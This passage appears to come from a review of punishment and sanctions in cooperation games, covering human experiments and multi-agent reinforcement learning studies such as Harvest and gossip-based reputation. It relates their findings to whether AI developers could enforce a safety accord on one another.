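*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) offers a different reply. In its model, players sit on a large grid, play in groups of five with their neighbours, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Some contributors punish defectors, and some defectors punish contributors. When contributions are multiplied by 3.8, clustering together lets contributors survive without any punishment, and the punishing defectors nearly always die out. When contributions only triple, as in the worked example, clustering is too weak to sustain contributors. If the only players are punishing contributors and punishing defectors, the contributors lose at any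 level of fines and costs.

Adding defectors who don't punish reverses this. Next to a cluster of contributors, they earn more than punishing defectors because they don't bear the cost of punishing, so they spread. They form a thin layer around the cluster and displace the antisocial punishers. Meanwhile, the punishing contributors expand into this layer, since its members don't retaliate. With fines of 0.2 and a cost of 0.09 per fine, the punishing contributors eventually took over the whole grid. Second-order free riding thus undermines both antisocial and ordinary punishment.

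The mechanism works only if punishing has a fairly high cost, because otherwise the free riders save too little to spread. When the cost is low, antisocial punishers survive or win. The mechanism may therefore not apply to the fining beam in Harvest, which has a fine-to-cost ratio of 50. It also needs a very large grid on which players meet only their neighbours. Even with 640,000 players, the punishing contributors only just survived the early stages. Szolnoki and Perc find that in a population where everyone meets everyone, the effect disappears and defectors win unless the multiplier exceeds the size of the group. The leading AI developers are much closer to this kind of population than to the grid, because they are few and all compete with one another.

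## Experiments with people on punishment and revenge

In theory, a selfish player has no reason to pay to fine another player in a one-off game, but people have done so in experiments since the early 1990s, with small sums of real money at stake. Most of the disagreement since then has been about whom they fine and whether fining makes their groups richer.

### Talking, fining, or both

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people who share a resource can keep promises to each other without an outside enforcer. In each round, players split their tokens between the shared resource, whose yield dropped when the group put too much into it, and a safe alternative that paid a fixed five cents. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, later summarised these experiments and some that followed. Groups whose members had 10 tokens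 each, and could neither talk nor fine, earned 37% of the maximum available to them. With 25 tokens each, players could do more damage:

| Players with 25 tokens each | Share of the maximum | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | no fines |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | no fines |
| Fines only | 39% | gain wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

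To fine someone, a player paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents, and the target lost 10 to 80 cents. Players fined more when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to it. Most fines went to people who had overused the resource. A few went to the most restrained players, apparently because someone who had just been fined guessed that those players had imposed the fine, which Ostrom calls "blind revenge".

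The groups that could only talk learned when somebody had broken an agreement, but never who. They scolded the unknown culprit anyway ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough. Players broke their agreements 13% of the time. The 62% that these groups earned is not far below the 69% for groups with one discussion plus fines. The comparison is imperfect because the groups without fines talked before every round, but it suggests that a good part of the gain came from agreeing on what to do.

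Ostrom and her colleagues also called back experienced players and let them decide whether to have fines, and how large. Four of six groups adopted an agreement with fines. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements 4% of the time, while the two groups that declined earned 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. Six groups is very few, and the four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the agreement. But *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar lesson from a later experiment that Ostrom worked on. Its players moved avatars around a computer world to collect tokens, which is close to a human version of Harvest.

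### What people will pay to punish

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied the question in public-goods games. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that people punished free riders heavily although it brought the punishers no material benefit, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) regrouped the players after every round, so that a punisher could not profit from the target's better behaviour later, and found that people still punished. These punishers were the kind of player Bowles and Gintis had in mind, one who enforces a rule at a loss.

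*Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) shows more clearly how large a loss people will accept to punish a defector. The experiment paired 999 people online for a single round. Two cooperators got 18 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 25 and the cooperator 9. Each player could then spend points to punish a defecting partner, who lost three for every point spent. Some people punished at the same level whatever others did, and the most common choice among the cooperators in this group was to spend 8 points. That cut the defector from 25 points to 1 and the punisher from 9 to 1, so these people gave up almost everything they had to keep the defector from ending up ahead.

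Other players based their punishment on what was normal. Li and colleagues let half of the participants adjust their punishment to how much earlier players had cooperated, and the other half to how much earlier players had punished, though neither affected the participants' own payoffs. Those who responded to the cooperation rate spent 1.6 points on punishment when almost nobody had cooperated and 6.3 when almost everyone had. In the other half, spending rose from 0.8 points to 6.5 as earlier punishment increased. So a group that already punishes defectors attracts more punishers, and the first person to punish in a group can't expect many others to join.

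### Punishing the contributors

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, and the results varied widely by city.

Students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In each round, every player got 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a player earned 12 more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. But if all four contributed everything, each earned 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. In the rounds with punishment, players then saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, and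 players did not learn who had punished them.

Four points were therefore enough to cancel the gain from keeping everything. Students in Boston spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing a group member who had given 11 to 20 fewer tokens than they had. If all three other members did this, the free rider lost about 25 tokens, twice the gain from free riding.

Punishment of free riders differed only a little between cities, but antisocial punishment differed enormously. Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some places people punished those who gave as much as they did or more just as harshly as those who gave less. The definition is rather broad, since it includes one free rider punishing another who gave equally little. Still, cities with more antisocial punishment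 tended to have lower average contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions declined over the ten rounds almost everywhere without punishment but held steady or rose with it, though in Athens they stayed at a level that showed little cooperation.

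Revenge explains part of this. The more punishment people received in one round, the more they spent on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was strong in seven cities and went in the same direction in all but one of the rest. People didn't know who had punished them, so they seem to have reasoned, like Ostrom's players, that it was most likely the high contributors, and punished them in return.

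Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people more readily tolerate tax evasion and fare dodging. They conclude that informal punishment works better alongside good courts and police than as a substitute for them. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and the direction of causation is unclear. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that low cooperation could result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it. In its own experiment, which varied the level of cooperation directly, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment.

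Boyd and Richerson's theorem that punishment can stabilise any rule also has some support from experiments with human players. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that the power to punish can help keep a harmful norm in force.

### When the target knows who did it

Punishers in these games were anonymous, which protected them from revenge. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players see who had punished them and punish them in return. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish at all. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2015) ran a longer game that gave players more freedom to take revenge, and those groups did not reliably earn more than groups without punishment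 either.

People who depend on a real commons behave similarly. In *The mixed impacts of peer punishments on common-pool resources*, Angelsen and Naime (2024) ran a game with 720 forest users in 24 villages in Brazil, Indonesia and Peru. Groups of six shared a forest of 60 plots. Clearing a plot earned the player 10 points but reduced every group member's conservation payments, including the player's own, by 4 points. After each round, players could pay 10 points to fine another player 30.

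About 64% of punishments hit people who had cleared more than the group average, and the other 36% hit people who had cleared less. These shares aren't comparable with those of Herrmann and colleagues, who compared the target with the punisher rather than with the group average. Players punished for clearing too much cleared about one plot less in the next round, while restrained players who were punished cleared about half a plot more. Antisocial punishment thus took points from both parties and then led the group to lose some forest. At all three sites, being punished in the previous round made people more likely to punish antisocially.

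Only 26% of players both limited their own clearing and directed most of their punishment at heavy clearers. About 40% never punished anyone, and 17.5% cleared more than average while mostly punishing others for doing the same. Indonesian groups punished about twice as often as the others, enough to make clearing more than the average unprofitable. In Brazil and Peru, clearing three plots more than the average was still profitable. Angelsen and Naime note that punishment probably looks more effective in the game than it would be in a real forest, because players could see exactly what everyone had done.

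*The cost of noise* describes online games in which the outcome of a punishment was partly random. The randomness led people to punish more, but much of the additional punishment was antisocial, and cooperation did not improve.

Large breaches may be the hardest to punish. In Fehr and Gächter's laboratory experiments, players punished the worst offenders most. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, staged violations in everyday settings and found that people did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, either by confronting the violator or by withholding help. People worried more about counter-punishment when the violation was more serious. These findings count against the hope that AI developers will overlook small safety lapses and punish large ones severely.

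### Whether the group ends up richer

Punishment can raise contributions without making people better off, because each punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the person punished. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber and colleagues found that a punishment option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and that the players who earned the most tended to be those who punished least. This doesn't prove that the others earned less because they punished more, since someone with an uncooperative partner has more reason to punish and would have earned less anyway.

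*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 7,100 people and 360 experimental conditions. It varied 14 features of the game, including group size, number of rounds, the cost of punishing and whether players could chat, while earlier studies usually changed one or two at a time. It ran each game with and without punishment.

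In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. On this scale, 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In the second wave, welfare fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be chance. These players cooperated a good deal without any threat, so punishment could add little to their earnings and could waste a lot of them. The effect varied widely between games. In the second wave, which repeated each game 8 to 12 times, punishment cut welfare by 44% in the worst game and raised it by 29% in the best.

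Whether players could talk was the best predictor of the outcome, over three times as important as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could talk, and less so if they could see one another's earnings. The fine-to-cost ratio, which gets so much attention in the theory, had almost no predictive value. However, Alsobay and colleagues only tried ratios from 1 to 4, far below the ratio of 50 in Harvest. Angelsen and Naime cite earlier work in which sufficiently severe punishment produced nearly full cooperation.

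The effect of punishment also depends on how the group's contributions determine payoffs. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment tends to be common. In the standard game, antisocial punishment damaged cooperation, as it had in Athens. In a second game, the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone got. Sanctions in that game raised contributions substantially, people punished less, and groups ended up better off. The second game may be more relevant to AI if a single firm can endanger all the others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

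### Sanctions that people choose

People often come to accept sanctions when they can choose whether to live with them. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose repeatedly between a group with sanctions and a group without. Most players avoided the sanctions at first, but over time nearly everyone moved to the group that had them, where contributions were high.

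In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), players could choose between punishing others themselves and paying for a common enforcer, like the punishment funds in the theoretical models. When the system prevented second-order free riding by also punishing cooperators who left the punishing to others, most players chose the enforcer, even though it cost money when there was nobody to punish. Axelrod's metanorm may therefore be easier to sustain through a paid institution than through individuals who have to punish their neighbours themselves.

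Ostrom's field research found that communities that have managed a commons for a long time usually use graduated sanctions, which begin with little more than a warning and become harsher if the offence continues. According to *Learning from regulatory failure*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, the accused and the enforcers both get a hearing, the group may change the rule if it turns out to be a bad one, and penalties follow only if the violations persist. In the laboratory, by contrast, a player reads a number on a screen and takes three tokens from a stranger. A warning gives the target less to avenge and gives the group a chance to find out that it has accused the wrong person.

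Graduated sanctions are weak at deterring a first offence, because the first penalty is usually smaller than the gain. They deter people mainly through the threat of larger penalties for repeat offences, so they work better on a fisherman who will fish the same water for thirty years than on a developer with little reason to care about later rounds.

DeCaro and colleagues also tested whether groups can learn to punish well. They had 288 students share a simulated resource, starting with no enforcement, with fines and discussion, or with fines and no discussion. Half of the groups then got guidance, which included prompts to discuss whether and why to use sanctions. Groups that began with no enforcement or lax enforcement quickly reached voluntary agreements and moderate cooperation. They stayed at that level because the agreements worked well enough that they never found out what fines could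 add. Among groups that had experienced abusive fining, those that got guidance did better, coordinating their sanctions and using them with more restraint. Many of those without guidance gave up on enforcement or built a cruder version of it.

### From students to companies

All of these experiments tested individuals playing for low stakes. The forest users, for example, played for about a day's rural wage. Much of the punishment seems to come from anger or a dislike of seeing a cheat come out ahead. A company's managers may feel both, but they also have to justify the expense to a board, and few boards would approve spending eight-ninths of the firm's earnings to bring a rival down to the same level. Companies might therefore punish less than students do. They might also take revenge less often, or more thoroughly, since a company can wait years and retaliate in a different market or in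 court. The finding that a quarter of punishments drew a reply therefore can't be used to estimate how often a sanctioned developer would retaliate.

Comparisons between versions of a game are a better guide to how organisations behave than the rates measured in any one version. A rule that players have discussed works better than fines without discussion, and players punish less when their targets can identify them and punish them back. Both effects depend on what the parties know and can do, whether they are people or organisations. Among AI developers, a supplier that stops selling or a rival that files a complaint can hardly stay anonymous, so the games with counter-punishment resemble the developers' situation more closely than the anonymous game that Herrmann and colleagues ran around the world.

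Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict how punishment would turn out in 20 new games, after telling them the rules and how the group did without punishment. The experts did no better than the laypeople, and both groups' average forecasts were barely better than guessing the same middling result every time. A statistical model trained on the earlier games predicted the results better than all 553 people. No comparable set of past cases exists for AI developers, so predictions about punishment among them call for caution.

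## Reinforcement learners that must discover whom to punish

People bring ideas about fairness, blame and revenge to a laboratory game. A reinforcement learner starts with random actions and a reward signal, so it learns to punish over-harvesters only if doing so raises its own reward.

Deterrence is hard to learn this way. Suppose agent A fines agent B for stripping a patch. A loses reward immediately, but B changes its policy over many episodes, and only then can A collect the extra apples that B leaves. A's learning algorithm credits an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode, and it discounts the later ones. At the discount factor that Perolat and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple in the next episode counts for nothing. The algorithm therefore counts A's loss but misses most of the benefit. Early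 in training, A also fines B at random, as often for restraint as for greed, so B cannot learn which behavior leads to a fine.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let ordinary independent learners punish each other in four social dilemmas. In one, the Coin Game, two agents get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. A punished agent lost 1.1 points, enough to make the theft unprofitable, and the punisher also lost 1.1. The learners never found a useful way to punish and went on taking each other's coins. They did no better in the other three games.

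In the experiments where agents learned to punish, punishing gave them some immediate reward. Whom they punished depended on the source of that reward.

### Removing rivals from the orchard

Perolat and colleagues gave selfish agents the time-out beam and tracked four things during training: how much the group harvested, how equally, how late in the episode agents were still eating, and how many agents were in play at any moment. The group went through three phases.

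For about the first 900 episodes, agents wandered and ate the apples they happened to find. The orchard stayed full, and the group harvested nearly as much as it ever would. Shooting brought no benefit while apples were plentiful, so agents quickly learned not to shoot.

By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at heading for the densest patches that they ate apples faster than the apples could grow back. At the worst point, the orchard was bare by about halfway through each episode, and agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

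The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents started fighting. When few apples were left, an agent could get more of them by first removing a neighbour. Agents then learned to shoot when apples were less scarce, and later when there were plenty. Meanwhile, the harvest rose to slightly above its original level, and the orchard lasted through the whole episode. In comparison runs without the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

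The orchard recovered because fewer agents were harvesting it. Each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, so in a group of twelve, one hit every four steps keeps about six agents out and halves the pressure on the apples, whether or not those six had been stripping patches. All other players looked the same to an agent, and its network had no memory of earlier scenes, so an agent that came upon a bare patch couldn't know who had stripped it. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that agents learn restraint from being punished.

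Late in training, agents did better by shooting, no matter how many others shot, so agents that follow their own interest all end up shooting. The group would have harvested the most if seven agents had never shot. But disarming agents one at a time would not have benefited everyone, because once more than five were not shooting, disarming another helped the remaining shooters and hurt the other non-shooters.

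Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. With the others excluded, it had the same reason to spare its apples as a sole owner would. It covered less ground than the other agents and collected more apples, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted most of the map.

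When all twelve agents could shoot, the walls on the map determined how equal the outcome was. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if one region had denser, faster-growing apples. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

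The recovery may depend on details of the set-up. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten selfish agents with a time-out beam in a rebuilt version of Harvest for 10,000 episodes. The agents' average harvest peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50 and did not recover, even though the agents could shoot each other with the beam.

Similarly, a race among AI developers might well become less dangerous because the strongest companies pushed out the others, regardless of how careful they were, even though nobody had enforced a safety rule.

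### Envy as a reason to fine

Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents want. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in experiments will give up money to avoid unequal outcomes:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent *i*'s own reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents *j*. The first sum measures how far others are ahead of agent *i*, and the second measures how far agent *i* is ahead of them. The weights α and β set how much each sum lowers the agent's utility. Loosely, the first term is envy and the second is guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

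Agents in Harvest eat at different moments, so comparing rewards step by step would make every agent envy whoever had just eaten. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced each reward in the comparison with a running total that fades over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The product γλ is a number below 1 that sets how fast old rewards fade. Each agent can see everyone's running total.

Suppose γλ is 0.9. An agent that strips the orchard at one apple per step builds up a running total of about 10, while the running total of an agent living off a four-apple patch, at one apple every 20 steps, averages 0.5. If the second agent is envious and there are five players, this gap reduces its reward by 5/4 × 9.5, or about 12 points per step. It can give up 1 point, the value of one apple, to fire the fining beam, which lowers the other agent's total by 50. The other agent then needs about 16 steps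 of continued stripping to get ahead again. The envious agent's penalty stops at once, so the learning algorithm can connect the relief to the shot.

One envious agent among five was enough to keep Harvest sustainable, and Hughes and colleagues sketch why in an appendix. If *x* of the N agents cooperate, and in the short run a defector earns *d* and a cooperator earns a smaller amount *c*, then a cooperator trails the group's average by (*d* − *c*)(1 − *x*/N). This gap is largest when nearly everyone defects, so envy is strongest when fines are most needed. The other four agents found that over-harvesting now brought a loss of 50 at the time and place of the offence, which they could avoid by leaving the apple alone.

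A defector's payoff exceeds the average by (*d* − *c*)*x*/N, which is close to zero when hardly anyone cooperates, so guilt has little effect until many agents already cooperate. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it.

In Cleanup, guilt helped the group but envy did not. When all five agents had the guilt term, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group earned a lot without needing fines. Envious agents could fine others for eating while waste built up, but a fine only discourages what the target was doing at the time. The target can avoid fines by not eating or by staying out of range, without cleaning the river. Hughes and colleagues add that policing can't start without offenders. Agents in Harvest first learn to over-harvest, which gives an envious agent someone to fine, whereas the first behaviour they learn in Cleanup is cooperative. If this carries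 over to AI developers, fines are better suited to enforcing a rule against racing ahead than a duty to carry out audits, and the White House accord asks for something closer to the duty.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the improvement in Harvest disappeared. An envious agent then reacts when the over-harvester may have moved on, so its fine no longer coincides with the offence and the target can't learn from it to take fewer apples. Sanctions on companies usually arrive months or years after the offence, but a company, unlike these agents, can read the charge and learn what it is being punished for.

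Envy was also wasteful. The group ate many more apples than selfish agents did, but Hughes and colleagues report that it lost "huge amounts of collective resource" to fines. They show the loss as the gap between two charts and give no total.

### When everyone is envious

The formula contains no term for over-harvesting. It makes an agent envy whoever is ahead, for whatever reason, which becomes dangerous when the target of a fine is envious too. In the example above, the fined agent ends up at −40. If the other four agents are near 0.5, its envy rises to about 200 points per step, giving it a far stronger motive to fire than the agent that fined it had. A selfish target has no such motive, so a lone envious agent among selfish ones doesn't face this danger.

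*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested inequity-averse agents in Harvest with a newer learning algorithm and the same fining beam, using groups of seven players who all had the same preferences. Selfish agents reached a collective return of 211, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, a figure that only fines can produce.

The average comes from eight training runs, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run), and its 95% interval is ±4,576. Seven runs ending near zero and one losing about 15,500 would produce an interval that wide. So in most runs the agents probably harvested almost nothing, and the heavy loss probably came from a single run with the equivalent of about 300 hits, at 51 points each, in 1,000 steps.

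Envy may not be the whole cause. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that have no envy term and gain when they estimate that others are doing well. One version averaged −1,604 with a similarly wide interval, a result consistent with seven decent runs and one that lost more than 15,000. In groups of nine, the inequity-averse agents fell to −12,818, and four other kinds of agent with social preferences ended below zero. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an envious agent in a larger group has more others to be behind, but they haven't isolated the mechanism. A beam that takes 50 from its target seems hazardous for many kinds of learner, and more hazardous in larger groups.

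### Paying agents to punish defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, left the agents selfish and had the environment reward them for punishing defectors. Five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds at a time. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, agents decide whether to punish the partner they just played, under direct punishment, or players in a round they took no part in, under third-party punishment.

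An agent that punishes loses 10, while its target loses only 3, a fine-to-cost ratio of 0.3. Punishing a defector earns the agent a bonus and 2 points of public reputation, but it loses 3 points of reputation for punishing a cooperator. Cooperating adds 1 point to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracts 1. In some versions, agents can see these scores and choose their partners.

When the bonus was 7, punishing a defector still left an agent with a net loss of 3, and no agents learned to do it. Every version of the experiment ended in defection, including those in which a good reputation could attract partners. When the bonus was 12, punishing a defector brought a net gain of 2, and every version converged to cooperation. In theory, reputation can make up for a punisher's losses, but here it didn't make up for a loss of 3. Where agents could choose partners, they learned to prefer cooperators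 but showed no general preference for punishers.

Agents with the larger bonus also punished cooperators, though at different stages depending on who did the judging. With direct punishment, they did so mostly before about episode 140, when they punished often and with little regard to what the target had done. This discouraged cooperation, but because nearly everyone was defecting, the agents had many chances to learn that punishing defectors was rewarded. By about episode 265 they punished only defectors, and from about episode 350 cooperation rose quickly.

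Third-party punishers were better at targeting defectors at first, and cooperation spread sooner, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had learned to distinguish them from cooperators. A group that quickly becomes law-abiding may therefore have enforcers with too little practice at identifying violators.

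The combination of direct and third-party punishment produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes, but also the lowest total reward. Punishing a cooperator takes 13 points from the group's total (10 from the punisher and 3 from the target), while punishing a defector takes only 1 because the bonus covers the rest. Under the combined arrangement, agents have two chances to punish after every interaction, so they mistakenly punished cooperators twice as often. Total reward was highest in groups that used direct punishment and let agents choose their partners. About a tenth of the agents in those groups kept defecting, but agents rarely punished cooperators. Similarly, people in the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues contributed more when they could punish but earned no more on average.

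This antisocial punishment was probably a mistake rather than revenge. The network that decides whether to punish receives as input only the latest moves of the two players being judged, so an agent can't learn to retaliate against whoever punished it. Among people, some punishment of cooperators is revenge, which this design leaves out.

A bonus for punishing also has to be tied closely to the offence. One of Tang and colleagues' comparison methods gives agents an artificial reward for punishing in line with a group consensus. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi avoid this problem because their environment records who defected and sets the reward accordingly. Their agents had to learn that punishing defectors increased their reward, but not what counts as defecting.

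### Reputation as an alternative to removal

Agents in Harvest can also enforce restraint by passing on what they have seen. In the main experiment in *Gossip Agents*, each of ten agents holds an opinion of every other, between −1 and 1, and updates it by three fixed rules:

1. It lowers its opinion of an agent that eats one of the last two apples in view, and raises its opinion of one that stands next to such an apple and leaves it.
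2. If it sees no apples, it lowers its opinion of every agent in sight.
3. It lowers its opinion of an agent that shoots someone in good standing. Shooting someone in bad standing carries no penalty.

Under the second rule, an agent can get the blame even if it arrived after others had depleted the area. Wu and Silva include it to make depletion a shared responsibility.

Agents average their opinions with those of others within a certain distance. They see one another in colours that depend on reputation, so they can tell whom to shoot, which the agents in the 2017 experiments could not. Training adds each agent's reputation to its reward at every step.

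Wu and Silva ran each version ten times. All the groups with reputations harvested more than 110 apples per agent, compared with about 50 for the selfish agents, and kept eating until later in the episode. They also shot one another less, so the orchard recovered with more agents in play, and removal can't explain the whole improvement.

An agent with a perfect reputation gets 1 extra point per step, or 1,000 in an episode, while its apples bring in little more than 110, so it has much more to gain from its reputation than from eating. The experiment shows that a large, steady payment for a good reputation produces restraint. It provides little evidence about whether gossip would do so where a bad reputation means losing only a few customers.

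How far gossip travelled affected the harvest less than whether agents had reputations at all, but it did affect equality between agents. When every agent shared its opinions with the whole group, the harvest was largest and agents aimed their beams most consistently at those with bad reputations, but equality was lower. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone could recognise an agent with a bad reputation, and that repeated time-outs left it little chance to recover. When agents gossiped only with their neighbours, the group kept most of the gain in sustainability without this drop in equality. When agents relied on their own observations alone, sustainability varied a great deal from run to run.

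Reputation had the opposite effect on punishment in the experiments by Dasgupta and Musolesi. When agents saw the target's reputation while deciding whether to punish, defection took over. The payoffs may explain the difference. Dasgupta and Musolesi's bonus depends on what the target has just done, so its past record is a distraction, whereas in *Gossip Agents* the penalty for shooting depends on the target's reputation, so an agent needs to know it. Agents in *Gossip Agents* still gain apples by removing a competitor, as Perolat's did, but this selfish motive is redirected toward competitors with bad reputations, whom they can shoot without harming their own.

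Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully. An agent that lied could get others to fire their beams at a rival without firing its own. AI companies that compete for the same customers would have an obvious reason to exaggerate each other's lapses.

### Set fines, few runs and no way out

The designers of these experiments chose the price of punishment, and that choice largely determined the outcome:

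| Sanction | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out beam, selfish agents | Time spent aiming | 25 steps of harvesting | To remove competitors |
| Fining beam, one envious agent | 1 | 50 | To police over-harvesting |
| Equal fines, selfish agents | 0.4 to 2.1 | The same as the cost | No useful punishment |
| Prisoner's dilemma, bonus of 7 | 3 if the target defected, otherwise 10 | 3 | Not to punish |
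| Prisoner's dilemma, bonus of 12 | Profit of 2 if the target defected, otherwise a cost of 10 | 3 | To punish defectors, with some mistakes |

A 5-point difference in the bonus separated universal defection from widespread cooperation. We can't use these results to judge whether a real sanction would work without knowing what the punisher would lose by imposing it and whether it would get anything back. They suggest checking whether the punisher gains from the sanction and whether that gain depends on the offence. A chip supplier that loses revenue by cutting off a developer has the incentives in the fourth row. A rival that would pick up the developer's customers is closer to the first row, and would gain from the sanction even if the accusation were false.

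Rare disasters are easy to miss with so few runs. If one run in eight ends in mass fining, as the figures from Mohamed and colleagues suggest, the chance that a study has no such run is about 51% with five runs, 26% with ten and 7% with 20. Tang and colleagues used five runs per method, while Dasgupta and Musolesi used 20. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings using three other runs and a score that penalised variation, but those settings could still lead to a loss of thousands.

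The agents also can't leave to avoid defectors or escape punishment. A harvester that the others keep shooting returns to the same orchard 25 steps later, and in the prisoner's dilemma an agent can't refuse a partner that chooses it, even a known defector. In the evolutionary models of Hauert and colleagues and of Rand and Nowak, the option to stay out changed whether punishment could sustain cooperation. An AI developer can stay out by declining to sign an accord or withdrawing from one.

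The simulations also largely lack retaliation against a particular punisher. Agents that see all others in the same colour can't tell which one shot them, and agents that see only the last moves of a game can't tell who punished them. A sanctioned company, by contrast, would know who filed the complaint or stopped the shipments.

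## Reinforcement learners built to enforce a rule

Selfish learners either failed to punish usefully or punished for their own gain. Some researchers therefore decide in advance which acts break a rule, or reward agents for punishing as others do. These experiments show how agents become good at enforcement and which rules they end up enforcing, but they can't show that enforcement would arise without such help.

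### A taboo on a poisonous berry

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put eight agents on a grid with berries of 24 colours. Eating a berry normally earns 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, each berry earns that agent only 1 point. Berries regrow quickly and the poison harms only the eater, so this is not a commons dilemma. It is hard for agents to learn which colour is poisonous because they eat many other berries during the delay. They also learn from stretches of experience 100 steps long, so the poison always takes effect after the stretch in which they ate the poisonous berry.

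A rule against eating the poisonous berry could spare agents from working this out. An agent that breaks the rule changes colour, and all the others can see this mark but it can't. Any agent can fire a punishing beam. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the agent that fired also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

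A correct punishment therefore earns the punisher the equivalent of nearly four berries, while a mistake loses it five. An agent gains on average from firing if more than 57% of its hits land on marked targets. A potential offender loses on average by taking a berry worth 4 points once the chance of a hit exceeds 4 in 35, or about 11%.

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game. The first had no rule, and the second had the rule against eating the poisonous berry. The third added a rule against eating berries of one harmless colour, an arbitrary norm that they call a "silly rule". Agents that broke it got the same mark as agents that ate the poisonous berry, and punishing them brought the same reward.

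Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a rule. When there was a rule, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which reduced the reward of both agents. Next they got better at hitting marked ones, so correct punishments became more frequent. They started to avoid the forbidden berry only after that, and punishments declined because there were fewer offences.

The arbitrary norm led to more punishment early in training because agents had two ways to break the rules. Later, however, agents with two forbidden colours ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, and they spent less time poisoned.

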